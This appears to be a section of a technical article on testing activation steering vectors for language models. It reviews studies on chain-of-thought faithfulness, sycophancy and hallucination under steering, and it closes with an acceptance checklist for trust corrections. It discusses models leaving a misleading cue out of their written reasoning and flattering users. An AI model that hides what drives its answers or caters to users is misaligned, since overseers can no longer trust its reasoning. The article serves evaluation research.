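When a steering vector built on one benchmark works on another, much of its success may be due to the second benchmark. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found this for a different kind of faithfulness in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions that included a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, pointing to a wrong answer. They used a steering vector to try to make the model mention the cue in its written reasoning.

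They built vectors for four kinds of cue and for three datasets, then tested each cue vector on every cue and each dataset vector on every dataset. A vector's effect in a new setting barely correlated with its effect in the setting where it was built (r = 0.11 across cues and 0.22 across datasets). It correlated strongly with the effect of the vector built for that new setting (r = 0.87 and 0.97).

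Part of that strong correlation came from using the same test questions for both measurements. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. After they corrected for the noise in such small samples, both were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the estimate for cues was imprecise.

The study has other weaknesses. Steering worked reliably only on Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. Nguyen and colleagues chose each layer by how well a probe scored on the test data. The layers also differed between settings, so the results mix the effect of the layer with the effect of the dataset. A single language model judged all the replies, and nobody had checked it against human graders. The finding suggests caution about transfer tests but does not establish a general rule.

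To check whether a document-trust vector imported from another benchmark still works on a new one, researchers can build a second vector on the new benchmark and compare the two. If both have little effect, the model may be hard to steer on that benchmark; if only the imported vector has little effect, it has probably failed to transfer. Llama's small gain on CounterFact could have either explanation. In a different comparison, Lou and colleagues report 54.4% for steered Llama on that dataset instead of 38.9%, so another vector or steering strength could apparently achieve more.

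A small net effect can also include a lot of random change. When Gemma 3 12B saw the professor's opinion on hard science questions, steering made it start mentioning the cue in 22% of replies and stop in 16%, for a net gain of 6 points. With a cue about how the answer would be graded, it started in 15% and stopped in 15%, for no net change. An intervention that merely disturbed the model would also produce changes in both directions, so a developer should report the changes in each direction.

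### Random vectors as a control

Comparing a steering vector with random ones shows how much of its effect any disturbance would produce. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) made this comparison to audit a vector meant to reduce sycophancy. They fixed their statistical thresholds before seeing the results and matched the random vectors to it by how much each changed Qwen3 14B's word probabilities on unrelated prompts. Matching by length alone is less fair, since two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

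The real vector raised the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.23 on the paper's log-odds scale. None of 320 random vectors matched it, and 95% of them had effects below 2.35. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly at right angles to the real one, so beating them is an easy test to pass.

Luo and colleagues therefore built 320 more vectors from the same contrast pairs, after randomly swapping the "positive" and "negative" labels within each pair. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector. This gave a corrected p-value of 0.016, which was above the preset threshold of 0.01.

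The vector may still be specific despite that near miss. If the differences within pairs mostly lie along one line, swapping labels and rescaling the average often produces a vector along nearly the same line. A quarter of the swapped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that outperformed it were above 0.8. A swapped-label control is therefore informative only alongside these similarities.

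The average effect also hid the fact that at least seven of the 128 test items moved 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. On independent data, the shift in preference carried over only in Qwen, and the gain in accuracy carried over in none of the selected cases. A developer who looked only at answer probabilities could therefore approve a vector that changes too few answers to matter.

### Long replies

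Most of these tests look for a short answer, so they can miss other damage that would show in longer text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models. When the steering strength rose above 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the steering goal, such as happy events the article didn't mention. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the goal.

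The first kind is more worrying when correcting a model's trust, because the text still reads well, and a search for the expected answer would miss an invented detail elsewhere in the reply. Braun and colleagues did not steer trust, so it is unknown whether steering it has the same effect, but reading a sample of full replies would show this.

Prompting alone preserved the quality of the summaries but gave weaker control in small models. In Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a prompt changed sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without one. Skipping the steering vector whenever the model's activations already matched the target reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

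### An acceptance checklist

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each method at one steering strength, chosen on held-out data, and requires it to meet preset limits on control, general ability and robustness to altered prompts. A developer who sets such limits after seeing the results can nearly always find a favourable reading. In a summary covering two methods on four older models, none of the eight combinations met all three limits.

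That result depends on how strict the limits were, but the rule for robustness, which uses the worst case instead of the average, is worth copying. For one method on Llama 2 13B, the probability of the target behaviour under altered prompts averaged 97.6% of its normal value but fell to 65.3% for the worst alteration.

The following checks apply the same approach to document and user trust.

1. **Fix the limits and the correction in advance.** Write down the vector, layer, sign, strength and scoring rule before the final test. Then set a required fall in expected loss and the largest acceptable drop on each of the checks below. Make sure the test is large enough to detect such a drop. If steering changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, equally in both directions, 500 questions are too few to rule out a 2-point loss with 95% confidence, while 1,000 are enough.

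2. **Use a second two-sided benchmark built differently.** A vector from NQ-Swap, where passages have a swapped name or number, could face intact and altered pages of drug information, or real search results with hand-checked errors. Calculate H, F, d′ and c again, with broken replies in the total. Build a vector on the new benchmark as well, to see how much steering can achieve there.

3. **Add irrelevant and misleading passages.** Include true passages about the wrong year or person, as Goyal and Daumé did, and false passages that do address the question. Count adopted distractors separately from other wrong replies.

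4. **Ask questions with no context.** Include questions that the unsteered model gets wrong, and report how many answers steering fixed and how many it broke. Do the same with passages that agree with the model, because most retrieved documents will not cause a conflict.

5. **Test user claims as well as documents.** Put the same right and wrong claims in a user's message and in a document, and set a limit for each source. A combined score could hide a model that has become better with documents and worse at accepting corrections from users.

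6. **Compare with random vectors.** Match them to the real vector by their effect on unrelated prompts, and run them on every check, including the questions without context. At least 99 are needed for a p-value of 0.01 in a single comparison. Add some vectors with swapped labels and report how similar they are to the real one.

7. **Read full replies and vary the prompt.** Check a sample of long answers for invented support, and repeat the main test with several wordings of the deployed system prompt. Judge the correction by its worst result.

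8. **Use fresh questions after a failure.** Once a developer has changed the strength in response to a failed test, that test has become part of the tuning data. The revised correction needs a new final set, with the original limits unchanged.
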